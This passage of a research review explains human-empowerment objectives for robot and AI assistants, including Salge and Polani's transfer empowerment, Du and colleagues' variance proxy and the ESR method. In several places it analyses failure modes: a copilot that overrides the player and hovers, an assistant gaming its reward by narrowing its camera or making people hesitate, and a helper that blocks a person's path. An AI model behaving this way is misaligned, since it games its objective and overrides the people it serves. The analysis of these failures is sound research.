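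*Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) gives better evidence that human empowerment keeps a robot out of people's way. A simulated robot learned to cross a space with five simulated pedestrians, using a reward that gave human empowerment a weight of 0.75 and an ordinary navigation reward a weight of 0.25. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their goals, compared with 10.7 seconds around a robot trained by a leading method without the empowerment term. They also took 9.1 seconds when they couldn't see the robot and so made no allowance for it. The empowerment robot took 10.9 seconds to reach its own goal, compared with 10.6 for the other robot. Thirty people who each steered one of the pedestrians rated the empowerment robot as more social than its competitors.

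The navigation reward still included hand-set values for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping a comfortable distance. The experiment therefore supports human empowerment as an addition to a robot's main task, the role Salge and Polani proposed for it.

### Why the person should influence the robot

Maximising human empowerment gives a distant robot no reason to come closer, and maximising its own empowerment may make it move away. The game companion stayed near the player because it maximised its transfer empowerment to the player. Salge and Polani think transfer empowerment in either direction would make a robot follow a person, but they recommend the direction from human to robot.

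In the simulation with the shutdown mechanism, human-to-robot transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person, at the shutdown distance. There the person can stop the robot by moving towards it or leave it running by moving away.

A small invented example shows why the ring forms. The robot can step sideways or stay where it is, and it senses only its own position. The person can step forward or stand still. The transfer is calculated with the robot stepping sideways unless it is off. The robot's own empowerment is calculated with the person equally likely to step forward or stand still.

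| Robot's position | Robot empowerment (bits) | Human-to-robot transfer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the ring | 1 | 0 |
| On the ring | 0.32 | 1 |
| Inside the ring | 0 | 0 |

Regardless of what the person does, the robot moves when it is outside the ring and is off when it is inside. On the ring, the person's choice determines whether the robot moves, and the robot's attempts to step sideways fail half the time.

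The person gains control over the robot's position where the robot loses it. This is one reason Salge and Polani chose the person's influence over the robot as the objective. A robot that maximised its own influence over the person might have an incentive to take control away from them.

Their other reason is that the robot can increase a person's influence over it by reacting more reliably to what it sees the person do. The person can affect the robot's sensors directly, for example by pushing it, and also indirectly, because the robot's reactions change what it senses next. If the robot maximised its influence over the person instead, the indirect influence would depend on the person's reactions. Salge and Polani say that the robot cannot optimise those and that the person should not have the burden of doing so.

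A robot can sometimes change how people react. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines an influential robot as one that earns more reward while causing the human to follow a different policy. Its example is an autonomous car that makes an aggressive driver more defensive by merging into the driver's lane. This ability strengthens the case against rewarding robots for influence over people in general.

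### Commanding a robot without language

To show the value of reliable reactions, Salge and Polani programmed a simulated robot to move in the same direction as the person whenever it had a line of sight to them. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot could see the person and the person was not close enough to shut it down, and it was highest at some distance. This shows that a responsive robot scores higher on this measure, although the robot did not discover the response itself.

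It also doesn't matter which response goes with which movement. If the robot responds to each of four human movements with a different movement of its own, the person has 2 bits of influence over it, even if the robot goes left when they go right.

A person can learn how their movements affect the robot by watching it. If they step left a few times and see the robot do the same, they can later step left to move the robot. Salge and Polani call these movements proto-gestures. With enough of them, the person would have a simple command language, even though neither side had explained anything and the robot didn't need to know what a command was for.

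However, a consistent reaction can be a bad one. A robot that always dropped what it was carrying when somebody waved would give that person reliable control. Salge later worked on a related method for training groups of simulated agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on three cooperative tasks. The method measures how much one agent's action could influence another agent's next action, so only influence on the other agent's decisions counts. Agents trained with empowerment as an extra reward reached higher scores sooner. Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not account for whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward to select useful ones.

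Some reactions are also harder to learn than others. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, give the example of a keyboard with scrambled keys. The typist has as much influence over the text as before, but typing is much harder. They therefore score an interface by adding two terms:

$$I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)=I(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1}))$$

Here x is the person's command and s is the state of the world. The first term is high when people use a variety of commands overall but tend to give the same command in the same situation. The paper treats this as a sign that the interface is intuitive. The second term is the person's influence over the next state.

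They tested this with 12 people, who moved a cursor with a mouse while the interface rotated the direction of movement. The interface tried up to 30 angles, using the score to choose each new one without being given the person's target. In less than half an hour, it found angles that let people reach their targets faster than random angles did. It usually settled on either a normal mouse or a completely inverted one. People can evidently learn to control a machine that reacts consistently, but this interface also searched for reactions that they found easy to learn.

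Salge and Polani's calculation can't represent the learning because it uses fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't account for a person seeing how the robot responded and adjusting the next gesture. They therefore think it is important to move to a closed-loop version.

### Freedom now or options later

A robot that maximises human empowerment over a short horizon could refuse to perform surgery for much the same reason as one that follows the First Law. A patient under anaesthetic can't act, so their empowerment is zero during the operation, and the benefit appears only over a longer horizon. Salge and Polani reply that the formula allows a long horizon, although for now the method is best suited to preventing obstruction and interference that have immediate consequences.

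Salge told Quanta Magazine that the method had not yet been used on real robots because of the computation it requires. The 2017 paper lists several ways to reduce this computation, such as discarding action sequences that make little difference, testing only a sample of the sequences, or estimating empowerment with neural networks.

Even with faster computation, the right horizon would still be unclear. If it is too long, most situations get similar scores, as in the maze, where every cell gets the same score once the horizon is long enough. Permanent losses such as death would still lower the score, so a robot that looked years ahead could have a reason to lock the door on somebody who wanted to go out in a storm.

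Reddy and colleagues found a mild version of this conflict in data from a game in which players land a spacecraft. A software assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. Greater influence over the next step went with worse performance, because the assistant was helping by overriding the player, but greater influence over the end of the game went with better performance. The researchers conclude that choosing how far ahead to measure influence requires knowing beforehand when users want their commands to take effect. Someone who expects a steering command to work immediately may not be satisfied with more influence over where they end up.

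Salge and Polani hope that a long horizon would also simplify their scheme. They conjecture, but did not test, that human empowerment alone would then lead a robot to preserve itself and respond to people, because a broken or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later.

### Which senses and whose abilities

In the shutdown and laser simulations, the person senses only their own position and the robot only its own. A robot that modelled people this way would protect only their ability to move around, so it would have no reason, for example, to leave the lights on for them. Salge and Polani describe the choice of sensors as a second parameter of the method, less obvious than the horizon.

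For animals, they appeal to evolution, which tends to remove senses that detect nothing relevant. For robots, they suggest choosing the sensors associated with capabilities worth preserving. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which capabilities those are, much as someone has to decide what counts as "harm" under Asimov's laws.

The choice of sensors also keeps the human and transfer terms distinct. If the person and the robot could both sense everything, the two terms would be identical. Salge and Polani want them distinct because they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of influence over the robot. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the person and the robot a single joint state with no separate observations, so it loses this distinction. Van der Heiden and colleagues instead gave each simulated pedestrian a grid that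 recorded its neighbours' presence and velocity. The grid suited a study of crowds but would leave out most of what people notice at home.

The robot also has to detect people and know what they can do. Salge and Polani admit that this is difficult, but they argue that once designers have supplied a reliable detector and a rough model of human abilities, the same principle will apply in a wide range of situations. This is an advantage over writing a rule for each situation. But a rough model can be wrong about a particular person. A robot that assumed everyone could climb stairs would assign little harm to blocking a ramp, even if that left a wheelchair user with no way in.

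### A robot that avoids what it cannot predict

If the robot learns its model while working, it will at first be unsure what its actions will do. This uncertainty lowers its estimate of its own empowerment, just as real unpredictability in the world would. Salge and Polani therefore expect that such a robot might initially avoid complex, unfamiliar things, including other agents. The avoidance could sustain itself, because a robot that keeps away from people has little chance to learn how they behave.

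Salge and Polani propose a process like the socialisation of children and young animals. Designers could control what the robot experiences, how finely it senses things and what it attends to, so that it gets used to people. They suggest that this is essential for people to be confident that a robot that learns about others largely by itself is safe. They offer this as a hypothesis, without testing it in an experiment or explaining how one would know that the robot had learned enough.

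Socialisation would also have to correct the robot's estimate of human empowerment, because the robot calculates it from its own model. If the robot can't predict the results of a person's actions, it will underestimate their control. A skilled cook in a busy kitchen might then appear to have very little control, and the robot could raise its estimate by getting the cook to move to an empty hallway.

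## Shared control without guessing the user's goal

A robot that values its own empowerment has a reason to avoid anyone who can switch it off. In 2020 Du and colleagues removed that reason by leaving the assistant's own empowerment out of the objective. They also left out transfer empowerment in both directions, so human empowerment is the only kind that remains. They trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the reward is

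$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}^{H}(s_h)$$

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the human, and c_emp is a weight that the designer sets. R_original covers anything the assistant has to do whatever the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. A designer who wants a robot to keep itself intact now has to say so there.

Du and colleagues wanted the person to remain the one who acts. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. They accept that either may be appropriate, but their method is meant for help like clearing the path.

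### A substitute for channel capacity

Computing empowerment exactly is practical only in small worlds, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. If positions and speeds vary continuously, nobody can list the outcomes, because two sequences almost never end in exactly the same state. Other researchers had found ways to approximate the capacity, but Du and colleagues judged these methods too slow for an assistant that learns while a person is using it, which needs a new value for every state it passes through.

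They replaced the capacity with a proxy that takes four steps to compute:

1. Start a simulation from the current state.
2. Choose actions at random for T steps and record the state at the end.
3. Repeat this N times from the same starting state.
4. Compute the variance of the recorded end states and use it in place of 𝔈ᴴ.

Salge, Glackin and Polani earlier approximated empowerment by counting how many different end states the simulations reached. In a continuous world nearly every end state is different, so the count would always be close to N. Variance avoids this problem by measuring how spread out the end states are. For example, four simulated runs that end at positions 4, 5, 5 and 6 have a variance of 0.5, while four that end at 1, 4, 6 and 9 have a variance of 8.5. The assistant prefers the state that produced the second set.

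However, variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, whereas empowerment depends on how many outcomes the person can tell apart and reliably bring about. If a person can reliably reach only positions 0 and 10, and both are equally likely, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all eleven whole-number positions from 0 to 10, again with equal probability, the empowerment rises to 3.46 bits but the variance falls to 10. An assistant using variance as a proxy would therefore favor removing the nine positions in between, even though this reduces the person's empowerment.

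Du and colleagues compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a simulated pendulum. Both were highest when the pendulum was upright and low when it was swinging too weakly to get there. The researchers left a rigorous study of the proxy's properties to later work.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Du and colleagues' block-moving experiment gives the clearest comparison with goal inference. The simulated person always headed straight for the goal. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal. Each method was tested in 100 trials with random goals, and a trial counted as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. Here they could estimate empowerment by counting the distinct end states of 1,000 simulated runs and taking the logarithm, and they tested the variance proxy separately. The table shows success rates, with the average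 number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

| Assistant's method | Blocks trap the person in a corner | Blocks trap the person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
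| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Assistant knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

At the centre, goal inference did about as badly with too many candidate goals as with the wrong ones. In both cases it failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited. Because the assistant learned about the goal only from the person's movements, it got no further evidence and never moved the block away.

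An assistant that maximised human empowerment would have moved the block, because it occupied a cell the person could otherwise enter. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the methods, for example by switching to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck. The example seems to support this more than it supports replacing goal inference with empowerment. A real person would probably point at the block or complain, and a better goal-inference program could conclude from the waiting that none of its candidate goals was right.

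The grid also suits empowerment unusually well. A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper observed that increasing the number of states a person can reach in these environments directly raises their chance of reaching the goal.

### Twenty people and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tested the proxy with people who shared control of a machine with software. In the game Lunar Lander, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which most people find very hard. A software copilot receives the player's command and can pass it on or substitute another.

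Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) introduced the copilot in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, given the state of the game and the player's command. The copilot overrides the player only if their command scores worse than the best available action by more than a set margin. Du and colleagues compared this copilot with one that also received the empowerment bonus, which they computed from the lander's final positions in ten random simulations. Both copilots could see the player's last 20 commands but not the flags.

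Twenty people aged 21 to 49 each played 25 practice games, then 50 games with each copilot. They were not told how the copilots differed, and Du and colleagues varied the order to balance out the effect of practice. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, a statistically significant difference.

The players also rated the copilots on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). When asked which copilot they preferred, they most often gave the empowerment copilot the highest rating, but the average was only 4.9. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The players' comments suggested that the copilot made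 the lander slower and steadier but gave them less control over the side thrusters.

The study is therefore evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it gave them more control, which is what an empowerment objective should do. One reason may be that the simulations applied random commands directly to the lander. The bonus measured how freely the lander could move, regardless of who was steering, so a copilot could ignore the player without losing any of the bonus.

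The weight on the bonus was also critical. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and settled on 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can go to more places than one on the ground. This sometimes prevented a landing. The game companion had a similar problem with victory, because winning ended the player's influence over the game.

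The study also had no condition in which people flew alone, so it can't show how much either copilot helped. Both copilots were rewarded for landing at the right site, and they could learn to guess the site from the player's commands. A reviewer pointed out that this already combined goal-directed help with help that ignores goals. The result is a good argument for adding an empowerment term to a task reward, but it doesn't show that an assistant can do without the task reward.

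### Counting choices from states alone

To compute the proxy, an assistant needs a list of the person's possible actions and a simulator that can start from any state. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and measure its choice by the states it might be in after n steps:

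$$DC_n(s)=\big|\operatorname{range}(S_{t+n}\mid s)\big|,\qquad EC_n(s)=H(S_{t+n}\mid s)$$

Discrete choice, DC, is the number of states the leader has some chance of reaching. Entropic choice, EC, is the entropy of those states, so it also depends on how likely each one is. If a leader is equally likely to end up in any of four rooms, discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is 2 bits. If the leader goes to one room 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, discrete choice is still 4 but entropic choice is only about 0.24 bits. A third measure, immediate choice, is the entropy of the leader's next action. It requires the least computation, and equals entropic choice over one step if every action reliably leads to a different state.

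The helper can estimate discrete and entropic choice by recording how often each state follows another, without needing to know the leader's actions. But the state includes the helper's own position, so the helper could raise these estimates just by moving unpredictably. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by calculating the leader's choice with the helper's actions held fixed.

| Measure | Information the assistant needs | Assumption about the person's behaviour |
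|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | All possible actions and the probabilities of their results | Whatever behaviour would convey most information |
| Variance proxy | All possible actions and a simulator | Random actions |
| Discrete or entropic choice | A record of past states | The person goes on acting as before |
| Immediate choice | The probability of each next action | The person goes on acting as before |

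Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helper with Du and colleagues' method in two small grids. In one, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that kept a door open. In the other, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and enough weight on later rewards, the choice-maximising helper let the leader reach the apple in both grids. With a short horizon and the same weight on later rewards, it blocked the corridor entrance to keep the leader out of a place with few options, and so kept the leader from the apple.

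Du and colleagues' method opened the door at horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear only at one or two. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, only two steps worked in both grids, and the default of ten failed in both. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the proxy reflected the helper's own freedom of movement as well as the leader's.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested immediate choice in larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choice protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward. The researchers think this is because the leader's choice changes all the time, whereas the reward changes only when an opponent catches the leader. In both games they computed immediate choice directly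 from the leader's policy, so these results do not show that a helper could have learned to estimate it by watching the leader.

The two approaches would also treat a person with fixed habits differently. Suppose somebody always walks from the bedroom to the kitchen, and a box blocks the door to the study. Random simulated actions would sometimes lead through that door, so the variance proxy gives the assistant a reason to move the box. A record of the person's past movements includes no visits to the study, so the choice measures give the assistant almost no reason to move it. Immediate choice is also low when a person knows what to do next and high when they are undecided, so the assistant could raise the score by making the person hesitate.

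### Outcomes that the person did not choose

The variance proxy and the choice measures can be high when outcomes are unpredictable, even if the person has no control over them. This is because, unlike mutual information, they do not subtract the uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known. For example, a lamp that turns red or green at random has an entropic choice of 1 bit, although nobody can influence its color.

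Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes the same amount of noise in every state, and much less noise than the effect of the person's actions. A simple case shows why this matters. If the effects of the actions and the noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

$$I(A;S)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{V}{V_{\text{noise}}}$$

where V is the total variance of the outcome and V_noise is the part due to noise. If V_noise is the same everywhere, ranking states by V gives the same order as ranking them by information. If it varies, the order can reverse.

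A NeurIPS reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper asked what a wheelchair that used the proxy would do at a busy street. At a pedestrian crossing the occupant almost certainly reaches the other side, whereas crossing through traffic has many possible outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that outcomes at the crossing have a total variance of 4, including 1 from noise, and outcomes in the traffic have a total variance of 16, including 8 from noise. The occupant then has 1 bit of influence at the crossing and only 0.5 bits in the traffic, but the wheelchair heads into the traffic because the proxy scores total variance.

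Other people can cause the same error. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) note in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that counting reachable states assumes only the person's own actions affect which states are available. Someone being pushed around in a crowd could therefore be counted as having more choice.

A learned estimate of effective empowerment has since replaced the variance proxy. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues tested both on the block-moving grid. With two blocks, the proxy did as well as their method and learned faster, but with five or more it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, the proxy scored about 5 points and the random assistant about 69. This is probably because random actions almost never complete a task as long as preparing a dish, so the proxy's simulations of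 random actions barely reflect what a competent cook could do. But Myers and colleagues used only simulated humans, so their results do not replace the evidence from the twenty people who played Lunar Lander.

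## A learned assistant and the link between empowerment and reward

Du and colleagues' variance proxy needs a simulator and assumes that the person acts at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues remove both requirements by introducing empowerment via successor representations (ESR), which estimates effective empowerment from records of a person's actions and the state of the world some time later. They also offer a theorem to explain why people with goals would benefit from an assistant that doesn't know those goals.

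### Learning what an action changes

Effective empowerment at a state s is the average of a log ratio:

$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

The numerator is the probability of a future state given the person's action, and the denominator is its probability when the action is unknown. If the action makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. One could estimate both probabilities by counting in a tiny grid, but in a kitchen that the assistant sees as images, most states occur too rarely for this to work.

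Contrastive learning turns the estimate into a matching task. The method picks a batch of moments from past play and, for each moment, a state from a random number of steps later. It then trains neural networks to match each moment with its later state. To do this well, the networks have to learn how much more common a later state is after a particular moment than in general.

There are three networks, and each turns its input into a list of numbers:

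- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state and the actions of the assistant and the person.
- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the same moment without the person's action.
- ψ(g) represents a possible future state g.

The inner product of two lists, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, is the score for a match. After ideal training, the scores are

$$\phi^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1P(g)},\qquad \phi'^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2P(g)}$$

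where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels P(g), the overall frequency of the future state:

$$(\phi-\phi')^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)}+\log\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

Suppose a person at a fork is equally likely to step left or right. A step left leads to the kitchen 80% of the time and to the study 20% of the time, and a step right does the reverse. The kitchen makes up a quarter of all recorded later states. If we leave out the constants and use base-2 logarithms, the first score for a step left that ends in the kitchen is log₂(0.8/0.25), or 1.68. The second is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1, so the difference is 0.68. If the step left ends in the study, the difference is −1.32. The average over all outcomes is 0.28 bits, which is the effective empowerment at the fork. If the assistant blocked one path so that both steps led to the study,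 the difference would always be zero.

This difference is the assistant's reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program improves the three networks on the stored data.
3. It improves the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning, using the difference between the scores as the reward.

Myers and colleagues say that the leftover constant, log(C₂/C₁), does not change which policy is best. That is true if all episodes are the same length. If the assistant can affect when an episode ends, a constant added at each step gives it a reason to delay the ending if the constant is positive, or to hasten it if negative.

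### Habits and the shape of the possible

The paper also describes the objective geometrically. Each action a person might take gives a probability distribution over future states, which can be drawn as a point. The points enclose a shape, and an assistant that clears an obstacle makes the shape larger. According to Myers and colleagues, the mutual information equals the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one.

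This holds for channel capacity but not for effective empowerment, which is the average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For example, suppose someone using the faulty lever that lights the wrong lamp 10% of the time chooses green nine times out of ten. The distribution for green is only 0.04 bits from the average, and the one for red is 1.79 bits away. Their weighted average is the effective empowerment given earlier, 0.21 bits. The largest distance is more than any two-position lever could convey. The shape therefore shows which options a person has, but the assistant's reward depends on how often the person uses each one.

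### The theorem and its assumptions

Let 𝓔 be the total effective empowerment, discounted over time, and J the average reward that a person obtains across all the goals they might have. The theorem states that for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where e is about 2.718 and information is in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). The number β measures how consistently the person picks better actions over worse ones, and at zero they choose at random. Rearranged, the inequality says that J is at least (e/β)√𝓔, so an assistant that increases effective empowerment raises a floor under the person's reward. The reward itself need not rise with the floor. The floor is also lower for larger β, which makes the guarantee weakest for the people who pursue their goals most consistently.

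The result depends on these assumptions:

- The person has a fixed reward function R and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward they can expect after that action. Economists and computer scientists call such a person Boltzmann-rational.
- Q is accurate, so the person correctly predicts how the world and the assistant will respond.
- The possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, with no state more likely to be wanted than another. The paper calls this skill coverage.
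- Under some pair of policies for the person and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of being reached from the start. The paper calls this ergodicity.
- The horizon is long, and the scale of the rewards keeps the person's expected total between 0 and 1.

The proof begins with the long horizon. If the person can move around freely, where they are in the distant future no longer depends on one particular step. The step and the distant state are still correlated, because both depend on the person's goal. Somebody who wants to be in the kitchen steps towards it now and is often there later. The distant state can therefore reveal no more about the action than the goal does:

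$$I(s^+;a^H)\le I(R;a^H)$$

The next step limits the right-hand side. Knowing the goal reveals something about the action only if it makes the person's behaviour more predictable. With k actions available, the entropy of the action is at most log k. A Boltzmann-rational person can't be very predictable unless some actions are much better than others, and Myers and colleagues show that if the values of the actions lie between 0 and 1, then

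$$H(a^H\mid R)\ge\log k-\left(\frac{\beta}{e}\right)^2$$

The information is therefore at most (β/e)². The paper tightens this limit by multiplying β/e by the person's expected reward and then squaring the product. Averaging over goals and taking the square root gives the theorem.

The quantity in the proof differs from the original idea of control. Klyubin and colleagues excluded correlations between an action and a later state that arise because a third factor causes both. In the proof, the person's goal is such a factor, and over a very long horizon it is the only source of the correlation.

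### Three rooms and two doors

An invented example shows what happens when some goals are more likely than others. A person in a hallway must go through one of two doors and then stay in the room they enter. The assistant can make the doors lead to rooms 1 and 2, or make both lead to room 3. The person gets a reward of 1 for entering the room they want and 0 otherwise. With β = 4, they choose the correct door about 98% of the time when only one door leads to the room they want, and choose at random otherwise.

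| Arrangement | Effective empowerment | Average reward if each room is equally likely to be wanted | Average reward if the person always wants room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors lead to rooms 1 and 2 | 1 bit | 0.65 | 0 |
| Both doors lead to room 3 | 0 bits | 0.33 | 1 |

An assistant that maximises effective empowerment chooses the first arrangement. When goals are evenly spread, this is the better choice and the inequality holds, with 0.83 on the left side and 0.96 on the right. For somebody who always wants room 3, the left side is still 0.83 but the right side is zero, so the inequality fails. The assistant never lets this person into the room they want, yet it still gets the maximum score because they choose at random between two doors that are useless to them.

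Myers and colleagues say that the argument also works when goals do not cover the states evenly, provided a correction term favours the states that people are more likely to want. Someone would have to know or estimate which states those are. This would bring back part of the inference the method was designed to avoid, although it may be easier to make an estimate for a whole population than for an individual.

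The link also breaks if the person's expectations are wrong. Suppose they want either room 1 or room 2, and the assistant swaps the rooms behind the doors without telling them. Their choice still determines where they end up, so effective empowerment remains 1 bit, but their average reward falls from 0.98 to 0.02. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes a similar point about mutual information, which a relabelling can leave unchanged while the success rate drops to zero. The person could learn the new layout by trying the doors repeatedly, but not if they can choose only once.

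The rooms example also shows that the ergodicity assumption is too weak. The person's first choice is permanent, so it affects the distant future directly and the first step of the proof fails. Yet the example satisfies the assumption as written, because an assistant that varied the arrangement would make every room reachable from the hallway. With β = 1 and evenly spread goals, the left side of the inequality is still 0.83, while the right side can't exceed 1/e, about 0.37, because the reward can't exceed 1. The proof therefore needs a stronger condition, under which the effects of any single choice eventually wear off.

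That stronger condition, however, weakens the guarantee over long horizons. The paper scales rewards so that their total stays between 0 and 1 however long the horizon is. If the effects of every choice wear off, a single action matters less and less to that total as the horizon grows. A person with a fixed β then acts almost at random whatever their goal. The inequality still holds, but both the effective empowerment and the lower bound on the person's reward shrink towards zero. The theorem is useful for making the assumptions explicit, but the case for ESR has to rest mostly on its experiments.

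### From two blocks to a kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on the grid in which an assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. The original test had two blocks, and they added versions with five, seven and ten. They compared ESR with the variance proxy, Du and colleagues' goal inference, an assistant that acted at random, and reward inference, which recovers a reward function from learned estimates of how good each action is.

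With two blocks, the variance proxy matched ESR, but on the harder versions only ESR clearly worked. The task also became harder for ESR to learn with more blocks. The published learning curves cover about 250,000 steps with two blocks and about 1.5 million with ten, and the rewards are much lower on the largest version.

The other experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a program trained to imitate human play, and the assistant could carry ingredients and dishes. In the Cramped Room layout, the cooks have to pass things through a narrow space, and in Coordination Ring they pass them around a ring-shaped kitchen.

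| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its lead over the other two methods is less informative, because neither clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen. Reward inference did far worse than random in Cramped Room, so beating it is little evidence of how ESR would compare with goal inference that worked. The comparison also lacks an assistant trained on the game's actual score, which would have shown how much of the possible improvement ESR achieved. That omission could matter a great deal in Coordination Ring, where every method scored below 9.

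In one episode from Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot. A different pot was already nearly full, and an assistant trying to finish a dish quickly might have gone to that one instead. Myers and colleagues explain the assistant's choice as increasing the impact of the person's actions, which the objective rewards. This is an attractive way to help someone with a good plan, but it could also help someone carry out a bad one.

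Three variations on the method performed worse, and they help explain why the original worked. When the networks did not receive the assistant's own action as an input, learning suffered, especially with many blocks. The researchers suspect that this input makes the estimate of mutual information less noisy and the true future states easier to pick out. A greedy assistant that considered only its next reward did much worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9, which is unsurprising because it can take several steps before moving a block makes a difference to the person. The third variation removed the random sampling of future states from the reward by assuming that their representations followed a bell curve. This made the method mathematically tidier but less effective.

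### Learning around a real person

Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from the simulated ones. Training the assistant with a real person would also be very hard, because it learns by trial and error while working with them. At one step per second, the 1.5 million steps of the ten-block task would take more than seventeen days without a break. The assistant would be unhelpful for much of that time, and the person might well change their habits to cope with it. The researchers hope that other learning methods will require fewer trials.

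ESR doesn't require the assistant to infer what a person wants, but the assistant does have to observe the person's actions. Observing actions is easy in a game, where every action is a button press. At home, a robot would see somebody reach towards a shelf and would have to infer whether they were taking a cup, moving it or pointing at it. The paper leaves inferring actions automatically to future work.

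Another limitation is that the person and the assistant share a single description of the world. According to the paper, an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit this to obtain reward without helping. For example, a robot could keep its camera on the person's hands, where each movement has an obvious effect. The effective empowerment it measures would rise even though the person could do nothing new.

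A more basic risk, according to Myers and colleagues, is that people sometimes want things that reduce their options, such as having a child. They also warn that anyone could reverse the sign of the objective and train an assistant to minimise a person's influence, perhaps to handicap political opponents. ESR needs neither a simulator nor a list of the target's goals, so it would make an adversary like the one in Guckelsberger and colleagues' game easier to build for complicated settings.

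The paper assumes one person to help. It notes that this amounts to empowering everyone other than the assistant as if they were a single agent, and that a designer could instead choose one individual. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how that choice affects someone else who is present.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies effective empowerment to text. It replaces the contrastive networks with a ready-made language model that estimates how predictable the person's next words are. This estimate gives an upper limit on how much a single action can convey. The paper also sets γ to zero, so the objective no longer adds up influence over later steps. The greedy assistant's poor results on the grid are a reason to be cautious about this simplification, although suggesting text may require less planning than moving blocks.

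*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals and ignores people's bounded rationality. It bases its own measure on an explicit model of how people behave. Myers and colleagues tried to supply the missing connection to goals with their theorem, which also needed a model of behaviour. Their assistant can learn without such a model, but judging whether its help will serve a person's goals requires assumptions about what those goals are and how the person pursues them.

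## A coding assistant trained to leave decisions to the programmer

A text editor records every keystroke, so a writing assistant, unlike a household robot, doesn't have to infer a person's actions. This makes writing a convenient setting for testing effective empowerment. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, researchers at Berkeley and Princeton, some of whom had developed the contrastive method, applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a person types.

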